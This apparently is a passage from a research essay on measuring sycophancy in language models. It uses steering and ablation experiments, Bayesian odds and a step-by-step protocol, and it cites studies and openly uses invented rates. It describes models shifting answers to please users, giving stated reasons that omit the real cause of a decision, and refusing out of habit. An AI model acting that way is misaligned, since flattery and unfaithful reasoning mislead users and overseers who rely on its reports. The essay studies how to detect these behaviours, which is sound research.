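Suppose someone who wants to keep their job asks for help with a resignation letter, hoping it will frighten their boss into offering a raise. A good adviser might object that the boss could accept the resignation. If the person had already signed a contract with another employer, that objection would make no sense. The objection rightly depends on the user's aim, which determines whether sending the letter is a mistake.

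"What the user wants" covers both the aim of the request and the reply the user hopes to hear. An objection based on the aim is good advice, while one based only on the hoped-for reply is sycophantic. If an intervention removes both, the objection collapses because the model no longer has any basis for thinking the letter is a bad idea, and an experimenter could easily but wrongly conclude that the objection was sycophantic.

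The experimenter can separate them by varying both. The invented rates below show how often a model objects to writing the letter before any intervention.

| | Hopes to be talked out of it | Wants it written |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay and get a raise | 85% | 75% |
| Has signed with another employer | 30% | 10% |

The user's aim affects the rates much more than the hope does. If the intervention removes only the hope, the two rates in each row should become equal, perhaps at about 80% in the top row and 20% in the bottom row. If all four rates fall to 20%, the intervention has also removed the user's aim.

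The tenant notice looks simpler because the harm falls on other people, but even here the manager's wish could matter for a respectable reason. An objection helps the tenants only if the manager acts on it, and a reluctant manager is more likely to. Let p be the chance that an objection changes the notice, H the harm this would prevent, and c the cost of objecting, such as annoying the manager. An adviser who cares only about these consequences would object when

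p × H > c

Suppose H is 10 and c is 2. If a reluctant manager has a 60% chance of listening, the left side is 6 and the adviser objects. If a hurried manager has a 10% chance, the left side is 1 and the adviser stays quiet. This adviser's objections would closely match what the manager wants, even though the adviser isn't trying to please.

That argument doesn't justify much of the 60-point gap. A model can write the notice and add one sentence of warning, which is almost no inconvenience to the user. With c at 0.5, the same adviser would object to both managers. The argument is stronger for refusals, which inconvenience the user more, and this is another reason to count refusals separately from objections that come with the notice.

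Published measures of sycophancy can also count legitimate dependence on the user's opinion as flattery. Jiang and colleagues treat every reversal in their study as sycophantic, reasoning that the user stated a preference but gave no new information. But they chose topics with two defensible sides and no correct answer, many of them about the user's own life. Whether a way of studying is good for someone depends partly on whether they like it, so the preference is information. Consistent with this reading, models reversed most often on education (39%) and relationships (32%), and least often on the environment (7%) and health (13%), where liking something has less bearing on whether it is good.

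Other details of the same study count against the view that most reversals were sensible responses to information. More capable models reversed less often, but if that view were right, one would expect them to reverse at least as often. The instructions also prevented the models from mentioning the preference, so they could not write the honest version of the answer, which is that the practice is good for someone who enjoys it. Probably only some of the reversals are sycophantic, and the reversal rate alone doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

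In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, independence and appropriate correction. A reply that acknowledges someone's feelings or responds to new evidence can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. They have tried this rule on only 48 examples.

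The rule gives an awkward result for the reluctant manager. The manager's unease is a cue, and the rise from 60% to 90% is a shift toward it, but the extra objections are accurate and important for the manager to know. A judge who looks mainly at factual grounding would find no damage, though one who looks at independence might, because the model would not have made them without the cue. The definition of an independent objection supports the second judgment, but it measures only dependence on the manager's wish, not whether the reply was bad.

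Researchers have not settled on a definition of sycophancy that decides such cases. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe it as a fragmented construct. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a model should give a user in most real conversations, because that depends on the model's role and the stakes. An experimenter therefore has to decide before the test which of the user's wants count as facts of the case. Otherwise, they could explain away any collapse afterwards as legitimate dependence.

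### How far one result should move the verdict

Bayes' rule shows how much a survival or a collapse is worth as evidence. Start with the odds that the objection is independent, then multiply them by how much more likely the result is for an independent objection than for a sycophantic one:

odds after survival = odds before × P(survival | independent) / P(survival | sycophantic)

Suppose 90% of independent objections survive the intervention and 30% of sycophantic ones do. If the odds were even before the test, an objection's survival makes them 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1, so the probability that it is independent rises from 50% to 75%. If the removal is incomplete, more sycophantic objections survive. If 60% do, the odds become 0.9 to 0.6, and the probability rises only to 60%.

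The next table adds the results for collapse and a case where the intervention weakens the model's use of the facts. Each row starts from even odds.

| | Independent objections that survive | Sycophantic objections that survive | Chance of independence after survival | Chance of independence after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean removal | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Incomplete removal | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
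| Removal that weakens the use of facts | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |

When the removal is clean, collapse is stronger evidence than survival, because it changes the odds by a factor of 7 and survival changes them by a factor of 3. But that depends on independent objections rarely collapsing. When the removal also weakens the model's use of the facts, collapse becomes poor evidence. An objection that collapses then still has a 36% chance of being independent, which is too high to dismiss it.

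The survival rates in the table are assumptions, but an experimenter can estimate them from cases where it is fairly clear why the model objects. When a manager asks to include the tenants' right but hopes to be talked out of it, that hope is the only support for an objection. The experimenter can estimate the 30% from the share of such objections that survive, and the 90% from requests to which the model nearly always objects even though the user clearly wants the task done.

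The starting odds may also be lower than even. Before the intervention, the three versions suggested that only about a third of the objections to the reluctant manager would remain if the manager had wanted the opposite, which makes the starting odds 1 to 2. If an objection then survives a clean removal, the probability that it is independent rises to 60%. If the removal is incomplete, the probability rises only to 43%.

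Repeated runs of the same test are not independent evidence, because a removal that fails on the tenant notice will probably fail in every run. Ten survivals therefore don't multiply the odds by almost 60,000, as they would if each were separate evidence worth a factor of 3. More runs make the objection rate more precise but don't improve the removal. A second direction, built from different examples and tested at a different place in the model, would add more evidence than repeating the same test.

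The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the model is refusing out of habit. Suppose it is equally likely at the start that the model is responding to the harm to tenants, refusing out of habit, or pleasing the manager. If the objection survives 90% of the time under each of the first two explanations and 30% under the third, survival lowers the chance of sycophancy from 33% to 14%. The chance that the model is responding to the harm rises only to 43%, the same as for habit.

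### Scoring the reasons

The experimenter should therefore score the reasons in each objection as well as count the objections. The table below uses invented data and sorts 100 replies to the reluctant manager by the main reason they give. In both possible results, the objection rate falls from 90% to 60%.

| Main reason for objecting | Before | After, facts still in use | After, facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
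| The tenants' right, or how they would learn of it | 50 | 48 | 12 |
| The manager's own unease | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| General caution, or no reason | 10 | 9 | 46 |
| All objections | 90 | 60 | 60 |

If the AI still uses the facts after the signals are removed, nearly all the objections that disappear are ones that appealed to the manager's unease. If it has lost the facts, the total number of objections is the same, but most of those that remain are generic. The objection rate alone would count both cases as survival. Errors in the objections, such as giving the tenants ninety days instead of thirty, are also informative.

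A model's stated reasons are much weaker evidence of what caused any single objection. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed the decision, and the reasoning never mentioned either. So a model can object because of the manager's unease but write only about the tenants, and the 50 replies in the top row may include some like this. The experimenter can still use the change in the reasons after the intervention, because the same tendency to leave out the real cause should affect the replies both before and after it.

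An objection given without reasons may still be sincere. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage from Anthropic's document that says Claude "does not need to share its reasons for declining", provided it makes clear that it isn't helping. A model that follows this might object briefly out of prudence. To compare reasons fairly, the experimenter can ask for them in a follow-up message, with the same wording and the same intervention in every run. Whoever scores the replies should not know which version of the message produced them or whether the intervention was active.

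### A protocol

The order of the steps matters because an experimenter who has already seen the objection rates can find a reason to accept or reject almost any result.

1. Before running anything, write down what counts as an objection, which of the user's wants count as facts of the case, and how to score reasons. Set the largest gap between versions that will count as closed, the number of runs, and the meaning of each possible result.
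2. Write the reluctant, plain and hurried versions of many requests, with the same facts in each. Include requests with nothing wrong with them, and versions in which a change of fact removes the reason to object.
3. Measure the objection rates without any intervention. Repeat some of these runs at the end and drop any request whose rate has drifted. Jiang and colleagues similarly dropped topics on which a model's usual verdict had changed by the end of data collection.
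4. Build the wish direction from separate requests. Choose the layer and strength by their effect on what the model thinks the user hopes to hear, never by their effect on objections.
5. Check that pushing the signal each way moves objections in opposite directions, and that the model still uses the facts, accepts reliable corrections and handles unrelated requests normally.
6. Remove the signal by mean ablation, then repeat the test by swapping in the opposite wish. Run random directions of the same size for comparison.
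7. Look at the gap between the versions first. If it has not closed, record that the removal failed and draw no conclusion about the objection.
8. If the gap has closed, compare the level at which the rates meet with the original rates, in log-odds as well as percentages. Then compare the reasons, and test the rival explanations that fit the result.
9. Report the verdict as a probability, together with the starting odds and the assumed survival rates for independent and sycophantic objections.
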